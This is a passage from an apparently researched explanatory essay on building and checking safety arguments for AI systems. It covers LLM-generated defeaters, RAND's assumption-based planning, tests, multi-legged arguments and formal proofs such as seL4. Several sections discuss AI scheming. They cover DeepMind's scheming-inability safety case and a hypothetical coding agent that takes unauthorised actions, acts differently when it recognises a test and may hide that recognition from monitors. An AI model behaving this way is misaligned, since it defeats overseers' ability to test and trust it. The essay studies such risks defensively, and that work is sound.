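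Line 6 now depends on lines 2, 4, 5 and 9, and line 7 depends on lines 3, 6, 10 and 11. These changes don't make the agent safer, but three people now have something to monitor.

### Defeaters from language models

A large language model (LLM) can propose doubts in seconds, so several research groups have tried using one as the challenger. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), a survey, found 14 works on using LLMs with safety arguments and similar documents. Six proposed generating defeaters. Only eight of the 14 described a study of whether the proposed use worked.

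*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 171 defeaters generated by GPT-4. Some were about the CERN argument and the rest about a 317-node argument for a car's adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Reviewers scored each defeater's account of what was wrong, where in the argument the problem lay and why it mattered. They gave each part 0 if it was missing or unusable, 1 if generic and 2 if specific and reasonable. One defeater, that the CERN system relied entirely on its beam-loss monitors, scored 2 for what and where but only 1 for why, because the only reason given was that the monitors might fail.

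The developers of the two arguments confirmed 25% of the defeaters as reasonable doubts or real errors. In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, a talk about the same project, Viger (2025) reported that about 52% were specific in all three parts, while about 5% were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair. Eight practitioners also tried the method on safety arguments and kept about 32% of the model's suggestions. About 23% of the defeaters in that trial came only from people and about 30% only from the model. The practitioners found the model especially useful as a check after their own first pass. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these figures may understate what newer models can do.

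Viger argues that a model's mistakes do less harm when it raises doubts than when it supplies evidence, because an invented doubt only makes engineers too cautious, while invented evidence may lead them to trust an unsafe system. This is right about any single doubt, but the developers didn't confirm three-quarters of the 171 doubts, and somebody has to read them all. A long list of answered doubts can also make an argument look more thorough than it is.

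Nor is it easy to say which doubts are good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, measured how far two reviewers of the 171 defeaters agreed, using Cohen's kappa:

**κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)**

Here pₒ is the share of cases in which the reviewers agreed, and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each of them used each mark. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The reviewers gave the same mark in 42 of 75 cases, or 56%, on why the cruise-control defeaters mattered. Both gave high marks so often that chance alone would have produced 57% agreement, so kappa was slightly negative. The highest kappa for any part of the defeaters in either argument was 0.44.

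Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to do the marking. They report an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 means every mark is correct. But they seem to have counted a mark as correct if it matched either reviewer. The program scored between 0.43 and 0.69 against each reviewer separately. It also gave the top mark for "what" and "why" in about 92% of the disputed cases, compared with 55% and 68% for the two reviewers. If one reviewer gives a 1 and the other a 2, a program that always answers 2 will match one of them. A company shouldn't let a program like this decide which doubts to ignore.

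*Defeater Cards*, the proposal of June 2026, leaves the judgement to people but asks them to explain it. It draws 16 criteria for recording a defeater from 46 papers and arranges them under six questions. A short card for the coding agent's permissions might read:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is in doubt? | Line 7, because the agent may have permissions that it lacked in the tests |
| Why does it matter? | The agent could disrupt a live service, and no test covered this |
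| Who raised it? | An engineer who maintains the servers |
| When could it happen? | After an urgent repair |
| Where does it apply? | Any service for which staff can grant access |
| How will the company respond? | New permissions expire at midnight, and the owner of line 11 checks them weekly |

One of the proposal's cards is about a drone that combines several sensors to detect other aircraft. The safety argument assumed that using several sensors makes detection more reliable, but the card lists an exception, which is that combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify their errors. An exception this specific is much more useful than "unless detection fails". So far, only worked examples support the proposal, and no study has tested whether the cards help other people find more assumptions.

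### Why the list is never complete

An eliminative argument refutes a list of reasons why a system might be unsafe, D₁ to Dₙ. To conclude that the system is safe, it also needs this premise:

**If the system is unsafe, then D₁ or D₂ or … or Dₙ is true.**

The premise that the list is complete can be false, like any other premise. Searching for reasons to doubt it means looking for missing defeaters again. Adding "or something else goes wrong" to the list makes the premise true by definition, but then nobody can refute the last item. *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* notes that eliminative argumentation doesn't guarantee that engineers will find every relevant defeater. The 94% from CERN doesn't show that only 6% were missing, because the count excludes any hazard that neither the team nor the experts thought of.

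Comparing two separate searches gives a rough estimate of how many doubts both missed. Suppose two people work separately and find 20 and 15 doubts, with 10 in common. The second person found half of the first person's doubts, so their 15 may be about half of all the doubts. That suggests a total of 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together they found 25, so about five are still missing. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. The calculation assumes that every doubt is equally easy to find, but both people will tend to miss the obscure ones, so the true total is probably higher. Even complete agreement wouldn't show that they had found everything.

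### When to stop

Goodenough and colleagues accept that people can raise doubts forever, and they stop pursuing a line of doubt when any further doubts would no longer be credible. The CERN team stopped writing when every branch of its argument was detailed enough to link to documents, and five other engineers then spent two weeks reviewing it. Neither rule is precise, but together they suggest some practical ones:

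- Don't stop until at least two people have searched every line separately, using more than one method.
- Stop pursuing a doubt if no plausible answer to it would change the decision to use the system.
- Bring in someone new before finishing. If they find a doubt that changes the argument, fix it and bring in somebody else.
- Search for longer if a mistake could kill people or if nobody could reverse it.
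- Write down the doubts that remain and give each one an owner. The CERN argument still had seven unresolved risks after the experts' review.
- Start again when the model, tools, permissions or users change, or when something happens that the argument did not anticipate.

The number of doubts an author has answered is a poor guide to when to stop. Goodenough and colleagues describe their keypad argument as 4|6, meaning they have eliminated four of six doubts, and they stress that this is not a fraction. An author could turn it into 98|100 by adding and answering 94 trivial doubts, but the two unanswered doubts, about whether the users and the conditions in the keypad trials were typical, would remain.

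## Working out which assumptions would break the argument

The coding-agent argument now has five assumptions: the test tasks match the real ones (line 3), failures are independent (line 4), the checker misses nothing serious (line 9), the agent behaves the same in tests as in real use (line 10), and the model, tools and permissions stay unchanged (line 11). The company probably can't investigate all five thoroughly, but it can start with the ones where a small error would most weaken the safety claim.

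### Ranking without numbers

The research institute RAND developed a method for finding the assumptions that could make a plan fail. It was meant to help the US Army plan after the Cold War, when no single future seemed very likely. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) calls an assumption *load-bearing* if the plan would have to change significantly were it false, and *vulnerable* if something plausible could make it false within the period the plan covers. Planners should worry most about assumptions that are both.

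Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, uses the example of a dinner for two on a restaurant's patio. The plan assumes that the other person is free on Friday, and that assumption is load-bearing whoever the person is. It is fairly safe if the dinner is for a spouse's birthday, but vulnerable if it is a first date.

In the coding-agent argument, the limit of 10,000 tasks a year is load-bearing, because an agent that did 100,000 tasks could break the safety claim even with a low failure rate. But the limit isn't very vulnerable, since the company's own system enforces it. The company may also be assuming that the model's supplier won't raise its prices. That assumption is vulnerable, but the safety claim doesn't depend on it. Line 11 is load-bearing, and it is vulnerable because suppliers update their models and engineers grant permissions in emergencies. Line 10 is also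 load-bearing, and the company should treat it as vulnerable until someone has studied how the agent behaves outside tests.

An assumption is especially vulnerable if the developer is working to make it false. Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro argues that the model cannot cause severe harm by *scheming*, or covertly pursuing goals its developers don't share. Part of the argument is that the model has too little *situational awareness*, or understanding of what it is and where it is running. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), an outside review, points out that situational awareness makes a product more useful, so the company has a commercial reason to increase it. The reviewers wanted the safety case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

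### Signposts and precautions

Dewar calls behaviour of that kind a *signpost*, an event or measurement showing that an assumption is becoming false. For the dinner on the patio, a rain forecast that morning would be a signpost. Planners can also take a *shaping action*, which helps keep an assumption true, or a *hedging action*, which prepares for its failure. If the car is unreliable, repairing it is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action.

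The owners of the coding agent's assumptions might choose these:

| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test tasks match real ones (line 3) | Employees submit a kind of task that no test covered | Add recent real tasks to the tests every month | Send unfamiliar tasks to a programmer |
| Failures are independent (line 4) | Two failures have the same cause | Write test tasks separately instead of copying a few | Pause the agent after one failure |
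| The checker notices every serious action (line 9) | Someone reading a sample of logs finds an action it missed | Plant known bad actions in logs and improve the checker until it finds them | Keep backups that the agent cannot reach |
| The agent behaves the same in tests (line 10) | The agent's written reasoning mentions that a task may be a test | Make the test machines resemble the real ones | Require a person's approval before the agent deletes anything |
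| Model, tools and permissions stay unchanged (line 11) | The supplier announces an update | Make new permissions expire at midnight | Keep the tested version ready to use |

Dewar and colleagues warn that a signpost should be unambiguous and shouldn't result from a deliberate attempt to mislead. This is a serious problem for line 10 because an agent might recognise a test without mentioning it, which makes the absence of such remarks weak evidence. Human approval would still limit the damage if the person giving it pays attention.

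Hedging actions are usually harder to think of than shaping actions, because planners have to treat a plausible failure as certain and then work out what they would wish they had done. Signposts are useful only if somebody keeps watching them. Feakins and colleagues complain that work on AI safety cases concentrates on the decision to deploy a system and includes little about continuing to reassess it until it is retired.

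The evidence for RAND's method is mostly anecdotal, and Dewar and colleagues accept that nothing done in the short term could prove it works. In late 2000, Dewar's team noticed that a manufacturer's plans assumed the economy would keep booming, which its head of planning had not realised. When the market fell, the company was less surprised than it would have been, but it had not fully considered what to do and was not prepared.

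Lines 9 and 10 are both load-bearing and vulnerable, so the method also doesn't show whether the company should spend its next month improving the checker or studying how the agent behaves outside tests. Comparing the two lines requires some arithmetic.

### Why very small risk figures mislead

Let A be the statement that everything the safety argument relies on is true. The probability of harm is then

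**P(harm) = P(harm | A) P(A) + P(harm | not A) P(not A)**

Here P(harm | A) is the probability of harm if A is true, and it is the only one of these quantities that the safety argument supplies. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) shows that it may be of little use for judging the risk of a very unlikely disaster.

Suppose a report estimates the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report looks solid, so a reader puts the chance that it contains a serious flaw at only one in a thousand. If it does, the reader thinks the chance of catastrophe is still only one in a thousand. The second term of the formula is then 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The catastrophe is therefore about a thousand times more likely than the report states, and almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

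One in a thousand is a low estimate of how often scientific arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate, from a statistical model of biomedical papers, that journals would retract between 1 and 10 papers in every thousand if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. Papers can also contain serious errors that nobody notices.

Their main example comes from particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists considered whether its collisions might create a hypothetical kind of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis with about 30 steps put the probability below two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

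The safety argument did have a gap. Physicists had reasoned that the collider was safe because cosmic rays constantly cause similar collisions in nature, and the Earth and the stars are still here. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people would observe a surviving Earth even if such collisions usually destroyed planets, because they can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The gap therefore seems to have been harmless, but nobody had established this when the collider was switched on.

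More extreme figures are no more reassuring. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. The chance of a mistake in the reasoning behind such a number is far greater than the number itself.

Ord and colleagues argue that when the calculated risk is close to zero, a mistake is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher, because almost any other value is higher. They accept that in general a mistake could equally well mean that the true risk is lower. They also allow for mistakes in their own argument. If there is only a 10% chance that they are right to raise the report's one-in-a-billion figure to one in a million, the overall estimate is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

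A more serious difficulty is that hardly anyone knows what value to give P(harm | not A). Ord and colleagues deal with this by calculating how low it would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. For the Large Hadron Collider, they supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they thought it unwise to assume a figure that low without further argument. The company can do the same for the coding agent by calculating how likely an assumption would have to be and then asking whether anyone can defend that figure.

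### The coding agent in numbers

An agent that fails on 1 task in 10,000 has about a 5% chance of passing 30,000 tests in a row, so line 5 uses that failure rate as the upper limit. At that rate, an agent doing 10,000 tasks a year would take one serious unauthorised action a year on average. The true rate may be much lower, but one a year is a cautious value for comparing the assumptions.

The safety claim allows no more than that, so it has no margin for error. Suppose the managers would tolerate slightly more than one but would stop using the agent at two.

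If the checker detects only 80% of serious actions, the tests limit only the rate of those it detects. With a limit of one detected action a year, the expected total could be 1/0.8, or 1.25 a year. The checker would have to miss more than half of all serious actions before the expected total exceeded two a year.

Line 10 is much more sensitive. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent behaves differently outside tests, and that it then fails on 1% of its tasks, or 100 a year. The expected number is

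**0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95**

The unlikely case contributes 5 of the 5.95, so running more tests of the same kind would help little. Ten times as many clean tests would reduce the first term to about 0.1 and the total to about 5.1, and no number of tests could bring the total below 5.

To find how sure the company has to be, let q be the probability that the agent behaves differently. The expected number reaches two when

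**(1 − q) × 1 + q × 100 = 2**

This gives q = 1/99, or about 1%. The company therefore needs to be roughly 99% sure of line 10, unless it can reduce the harm if line 10 is false. For example, if human reviewers stopped nine in ten of the agent's serious actions, whether or not line 10 was true, the expected number would fall from 5.95 to about 0.6. This calculation also assumes that the reviewers keep paying attention.

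An average of 5.95 serious actions a year also doesn't describe a typical year. The company would most likely see one or none, with a 5% chance of about a hundred. A manager might reasonably refuse to accept that risk even if the average were lower.

Similar calculations give a limit for each assumption, supposing that the other four are true:

| Assumption | The expected number passes two a year if |
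|---|---|
| Test tasks match real ones (line 3) | More than about 1% of real tasks are of an untested kind, on which the agent fails 1 time in 100 |
| Failures are independent (line 4) | The test tasks come in groups of more than two that always pass or fail together |
| The checker notices every serious action (line 9) | It misses more than half |
| The agent behaves the same in tests (line 10) | The chance that it doesn't is above about 1%, with a 1% failure rate if so |
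| Model, tools and permissions stay unchanged (line 11) | A change raises the failure rate to 1% for more than about four days a year |

The limit for line 4 is stricter than it may look. Suppose the testers wrote 300 tasks and made 100 slight variations of each. If all the variations of a task pass or fail together, the 30,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 300 independent tests, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to 1%, or 100 serious actions a year. The statistician responsible for line 4 should ask how the testers produced the tasks.

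These limits also help an author decide when a simplification is acceptable. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) asks authors to look for "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are not strictly true but may be true enough for the decision. Barrett and colleagues tried this on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its product code, and judged the search to be one of the most valuable additions to current practice. In our example, line 9 may well be true enough even if the checker misses 5% of serious actions, but a 5% doubt about line 10 is too large.

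### How rare a failure tests can rule out

To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below p, testers need about 3/p tests in a row without a failure. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million tests.

Aviation requires far lower failure rates than these. Bloomfield and Rushby quote a requirement that some failures be so rare that nobody expects one in the lifetime of all aircraft of a given type. Engineers usually take this to mean less than one failure in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, so a thousand aircraft would have to fly day and night for about 340 years.

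In 1993 two pairs of researchers, Ricky Butler and George Finelli at NASA and Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini in London, concluded that testing cannot establish such low failure rates for software. Littlewood and Strigini gave a rule of thumb that if a program has run for some time without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. If the coding agent completed 30,000 tests without a serious unauthorised action, it would have about even odds of completing the next 30,000 tasks, or three years' work, without one.

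Tests alone also cannot show that a model meets the safety target in Buhl and colleagues' sketch for a frontier model, which is a chance of catastrophe below one in ten million per year. Showing this by observation would take about 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe, even if the model and its users never changed.

Aircraft makers can make up for this with their knowledge of how their systems work. AI developers mostly lack such knowledge of their own systems, so for very rare failures they need another kind of argument in addition to their tests.

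### When a second argument helps

A second argument can greatly reduce the risk from flaws in the first. Suppose the coding-agent company builds a barrier that should stop the agent from reaching live services, backups or the internet, whatever it tries to do. The company then has one safety argument based on the tests and another based on the barrier. Safety engineers call this a *multi-legged argument*, because either leg can support the claim.

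Suppose each leg has a 5% chance of being flawed. If either one is sound, the agent takes at most one serious unauthorised action a year, and if both are flawed it takes 100. If their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The expected number of these actions is then about 1.25 a year, compared with 5.95 for the tests alone.

The calculation changes if both legs rely on the same assumption. An engineer who gives the agent access to a live service makes the test results out of date and also opens the barrier. Let s be the chance that the shared assumption is false, and let q₁ and q₂ be the chances that each leg fails for some other reason. Then

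**P(both fail) = s + (1 − s) q₁q₂**

If s is 2% and the other two are still 5%, the chance that both legs fail is about 2.2%, and the expected number rises to about 3.2. Adding a third or fourth leg that relies on the same assumption can't bring the chance of failure below 2%. At that point the company would do better to make sure nobody can change the agent's permissions without review.

Butler and Finelli raised this problem for programs written several times by separate teams. Engineers hoped the versions would fail independently, so that if one failed, another could still work. Butler and Finelli argued that experiments could not establish independence at the very low failure rates that mattered, and that the other arguments for it were too weak.

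Ord and colleagues consider Giddings and Mangano's 2008 case that the Large Hadron Collider would not cause a black-hole disaster a good example of several arguments supporting each other. Giddings and Mangano argued that any black holes would quickly decay. If they didn't decay, they would probably keep their electric charge, and then the cosmic-ray collisions that the Earth has already survived would be good evidence of safety. If they didn't keep their charge either, they would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still observe. Each later argument covers a possible failure of the one before, although Ord and colleagues thought the theories behind all of them might still be inadequate.

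Google DeepMind's case on scheming also has two arguments. Its premise is that a misaligned model would need both situational awareness and the ability to act as stealthily as the most skilled people to cause severe harm, so showing that the model lacks either one would be enough. Both arguments depend on this premise, and the outside reviewers looked for counterexamples to it.

The reviewers found two software accidents that involved no stealth. CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 crashed 8.5 million computers and cost the United Kingdom alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty code sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The reviewers set the threshold for severe harm at $1 billion in losses, so only the CrowdStrike accident clearly qualifies. That one example still casts doubt on the shared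 claim, because it suggests that a model with access to a powerful system might need to get only one bad change through to cause severe harm. If so, both legs fail together, however well the model's abilities have been measured.

### Whether to put a number on confidence

The probabilities in the coding-agent example are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain. Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate confidence in the fragment of an AI safety case described earlier, in which a developer detects a new kind of cyberattack and takes its model offline within seven days. They used illustrative probabilities, such as 60% for detecting every new attack within a day. Multiplying the probabilities that the parts are true gave 20% confidence in the claim. Adding up the probabilities that the parts are false and subtracting the total from 1 gave a negative number, which they rounded up to zero.

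Both rules penalise thoroughness, because writing down another uncertain premise always lowers the result. Multiplying also assumes the parts are independent, which Barrett and colleagues doubted because the same people and budget might support detection, revision of the safety case and shutdown. They concluded that reliable figures are hard to get but that trying to estimate them can improve a safety case. They also had language models play a panel of experts so that other people could reproduce the estimates, though a reproducible estimate can still be inaccurate.

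NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined twelve earlier proposals for calculating confidence. They first tried to reproduce the examples in each proposal, then looked for similar cases in which the technique would give an implausible answer. They found such cases for nine of the twelve. For most of the proposals, the only evidence was a worked example with a plausible result.

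This could happen with a weighted average, which one of the proposals uses. Suppose an engineer has very high confidence in a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, but very low confidence in the specification itself. With equal weights, the average gives medium confidence that the program computes the right thing. But even a perfect proof gives no reason to believe this if the specification is wrong.

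Graydon and Holloway conclude that such techniques need more validation before anyone recommends them for deciding whether to use a critical system. Their counterexamples don't show that calculation is worse than unaided judgement. They acknowledge that an imperfect technique might still beat the alternatives on average, but establishing this would take controlled experiments or historical studies.

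Bloomfield and Rushby, who support numerical confidence, have since changed their method. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they no longer recommend general use of the two rules that Barrett and colleagues applied, because those rules produce very low figures and take little account of how the argument is built. In their new method, the calculation depends on why a claim has several supporting claims. For example, if testing and code analysis remove different doubts about a program, combining them can raise confidence instead of lowering it. They say the method escapes Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. It is an improvement, but it does not provide the experimental evidence that Graydon and Holloway asked for.

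Bloomfield and Rushby treat the figures as subjective and secondary to checking the logic and searching for defeaters. *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a presentation about software for their approach, recommends using numerical doubt to track the weak parts of an argument rather than to make the overall decision. Similarly, when two reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case tried to weigh its evidence formally, they found the exercise valuable but the results "not directly useful".

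Leaving out numbers has its own dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that before the American-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that when people cannot avoid a choice, they have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities from expert judgement. A company that declines to estimate line 10 still has to decide whether to use the agent.

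Numbers are most useful here for finding out how much doubt is acceptable in a decision. The owner of line 10 may not know whether the chance of different behaviour is 2% or 20%, but both are above the limit of about 1%. Unless someone can justify a figure below that limit, the company should investigate line 10 further or restrict what the agent can do.

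## What a mathematical proof covers and what it leaves to assumption

The barrier around the coding agent is ordinary software, so the company could try to prove that it works instead of only testing it. A proof can cover every case, including those no tester thought of. But someone still has to show that the real barrier matches its description in the proof.

Any proof about a real system has three parts:

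- The *model* describes mathematically how the system and its surroundings behave. For the barrier, it might state that every message from the agent goes through a filter, and that the filter forwards only messages to addresses on an approved list.
- The *specification* states what the system must do or must never do. Here it is that no message from the agent reaches an address off the list.
- The *derivation* gets from the model to the specification by fixed rules of logic.

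The derivation takes one line and is obviously correct, yet the barrier can still fail. The agent might save a file to a shared disk that a live service reads, a route the model left out. Or the approved list might include a public website for sharing code, where the agent could post the company's passwords. The model would then be accurate and the theorem true, but the specification would allow the harm.

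As a safety argument, the proof looks like this:

1. The real barrier behaves as the model describes.
2. Everything the model describes meets the specification.
3. A barrier that meets the specification prevents the harm.
4. So the real barrier prevents the harm.

A computer can check only line 2, the derivation. Suppose the chance of a mistake is 2% for line 1, 1% for line 2 and 3% for line 3. The chance that at least one line is false could then be as high as 6%. Checking the derivation by machine might cut the 1% to almost nothing, but that still leaves about 5%, nearly all of it from possible mistakes in the model and the specification.

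### What the seL4 proofs assume

seL4 is a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. Its developers proved that its C code meets a formal specification, and for some processors they extended the proof to the binary code that the machine runs. The proofs rule out whole classes of common programming errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what else has to be true:

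| Assumption | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| The handwritten assembly code is correct (about 340 lines for ARM processors) | An instruction that runs when a program enters the kernel is wrong |
| The hardware works as the formal model predicts | A chip is faulty, or somebody has tampered with it |
| The kernel manages the processor's caches and address tables correctly | The processor uses an out-of-date copy of some data |
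| The boot code (about 1,200 lines) starts the kernel in the right state | The kernel starts with a mistake already in memory |
| The developers identified every condition needed for the kernel's own memory to behave normally | They missed one |
| No other device interferes with memory | A network card overwrites part of the kernel |
| The model includes every channel through which secrets can leak | A program works out a secret from how long an operation takes |

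The developers know that the last assumption is false, because their model leaves out timing. This assumption matters only for the proof that secrets don't leak, which covers only the channels in the model. The assumption about the kernel's own memory is unusual because the computer checked that the kernel satisfies each condition on the developers' list but could not check that the list was complete. An author who eliminates doubts about a system one by one also assumes that the list of doubts is complete.

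Someone who wants to trust seL4 can therefore focus on a few specific assumptions instead of reading thousands of lines of code. The list of assumptions can also get shorter. For some processors, the developers no longer have to assume that the compiler translates C into binary code correctly, because an automatic tool now checks the compiler's output. The developers think they could in theory remove all the present assumptions by proving more, but some assumption about the physical world would always remain, such as that no cosmic ray changes the computer's memory.

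The derivation itself rests on two further assumptions, that the logic is consistent and that the proof checker works. The developers advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about the other list of assumptions instead. Users also have to check that the proofs apply to their own machine, since the properties proved for seL4 vary between processors and configurations. A company that built its barrier on an unverified configuration would be relying on a different system's track record, as the engineers of Ariane 5 did.

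### Bugs around verified software

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three programs with machine-checked proofs. Each program keeps copies of the same data on several computers, which is notoriously hard to get right. The researchers read the code and tested it with disturbances such as duplicated messages and failed disk operations. They found 16 bugs:

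| System | Connecting code | Specification | Verification tools | Proved protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Verdi | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A *protocol* here is the set of rules the computers follow to keep their copies consistent. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs, including bugs in the protocols. They found no protocol bugs, although mature programs without proofs have many.

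Most of the bugs were in the *shim layer*, the code connecting the verified program to the operating system. The proofs rested on false assumptions about how this code behaved. Chapar's proved method, for example, needed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates in a way that could lose or duplicate messages. One lost message could prevent a server's users from ever seeing an update. Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps destroyed data.

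One of the eleven crashes and errors in this group started in code generated from the verified part of Verdi. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind and then tried to catch up, a verified function on another server ran out of memory. The function's logic was correct, but the proof did not cover how much memory the function would use.

The bug in IronFleet's specification is the most worrying for anyone who plans to rely on proofs. Users of such a program expect it to carry out each request exactly once, even if the network delivers the request twice. IronFleet did this, but its specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the protection off, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include this property. That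 definition may be reasonable, but a program that meets it could still process the same bank payment twice.

Two of the bugs in the verification tools could make them accept incorrect programs, so even line 2 of the barrier argument calls for some caution. The seL4 developers reduce this risk by using a proof checker designed to keep the trusted code small.

The study covered only three programs, all research prototypes, so it can't show how common such bugs are elsewhere. It does suggest checking interfaces like the faulty ones it found, which typically had only a few hundred lines of code. The researchers' testing toolkit concentrated on those interfaces and could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. They also recommend breaking a verified program on purpose to see whether verification fails, because if it still passes, the specification is missing something.

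### Robustness certificates for neural networks

For a neural network, the commonest kind of proof is a *robustness certificate*, which guarantees that small changes to one input won't change the output:

**If ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, then f(x′) = f(x).**

Here x is an input such as a photograph of a stop sign, x′ is an altered version, and f(x) is the network's answer. The size of the change, ‖x′ − x‖, is often measured as the largest change to any single pixel. If ε is 2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the certificate covers all changes of up to 2 per pixel, no matter how many pixels change.

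Real changes can easily be larger than that. A sticker on the sign might change a few hundred pixels by 100 or more, and if the camera tilts slightly, pixels along the edges of the letters switch from white to red. The certificate doesn't cover the tilt, even though a person would barely notice it. It also covers only variations of one photograph, and it doesn't show that the original answer was right, so a network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign can have a valid certificate for that mistake.

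Rounding can invalidate even a correctly derived certificate. Proofs often treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers keep a limited number of digits. In a common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0 instead of 1, because the format can't represent 16,777,217. A network adds up thousands of numbers, so its result can depend on the order of addition, and two machines can give slightly different results. Suppose the proof shows that "stop sign" always scores at least m higher than any other answer, and rounding can change each score by up to δ. The certificate is safe only if m is greater than 2δ, because rounding could lower the "stop sign" score by δ and raise another score by δ. The proof therefore has to account for rounding in both the network and the verification program.

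The size of the network also limits what can be proved. Many networks use units that are either off, outputting zero for a negative input, or on, passing a positive input through unchanged. A network with 300 of these units has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of on and off units. Verification tools can rule out most combinations in large groups, but in the worst case, every known exact method takes exponentially longer as the network grows.

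A method that takes less computation is to limit how much each layer of the network can magnify a change. If each layer at most doubles it, ten layers magnify it by at most 1,024 times and thirty layers by at most about a billion. The actual magnification is usually much smaller, but the proof has to use the upper limit, so the largest ε it can certify shrinks towards zero as layers are added. For this reason, certificates have been practical mainly for networks far smaller than a frontier language model. Language models also present an obstacle that more computing power would not remove, because the distance between two inputs is a poor measure of how much their meanings differ. For example, adding "not" to an instruction changes only a few characters but should change the answer.

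### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to use proofs without understanding the inside of the network. An advanced AI suggests actions, and a separate system approves only those it can show to be safe. This requires a safety specification, a *world model* that describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a *verifier* that produces the guarantee. The guarantee can be a proof for all inputs, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a limit that improves with more computation. The world model must include every possible effect that matters to the specification.

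Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests can't provide this level of confidence. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison is fair, although the Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed despite advances in theory.

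Andrew Dickson thinks the proposal underestimates how hard the world is to model. His example in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs would not make the software malfunction, but they proved nothing about the landing. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of that risk.

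His other main example is a machine that makes DNA to order and comes with a proof that it can't make anything harmful. He argues that predicting precisely what a new virus would do would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Someone would also have to measure the body's starting state in enough detail. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar complaint about biology in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, where he likens what the proposal needs to a thousand years of progress.

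A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that the proposal's supporters had instead suggested a machine that provably can't make certain listed pathogens. Proving this doesn't require simulating a body, and it looks much more achievable. But the safety argument then depends on the assumption that every dangerous sequence is on the list, which a proof about the machine doesn't support.

Dickson also asks how a buyer could know that their machine matches the one in the proof. It might have a manufacturing defect or a secret back door. A user of a chatbot on a distant server can't inspect the machine at all. This objection applies to every proof about a physical system, and the seL4 developers accept it by listing correct hardware as an assumption.

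### Models that are vague on purpose

Nora Ammann, one of the proposal's co-authors, answers the main objection in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She agrees that no model is a perfect picture of the world but argues that a guarantee doesn't need one. Let R be everything the real system might do, M everything the model allows, and S everything the specification permits. The argument is then

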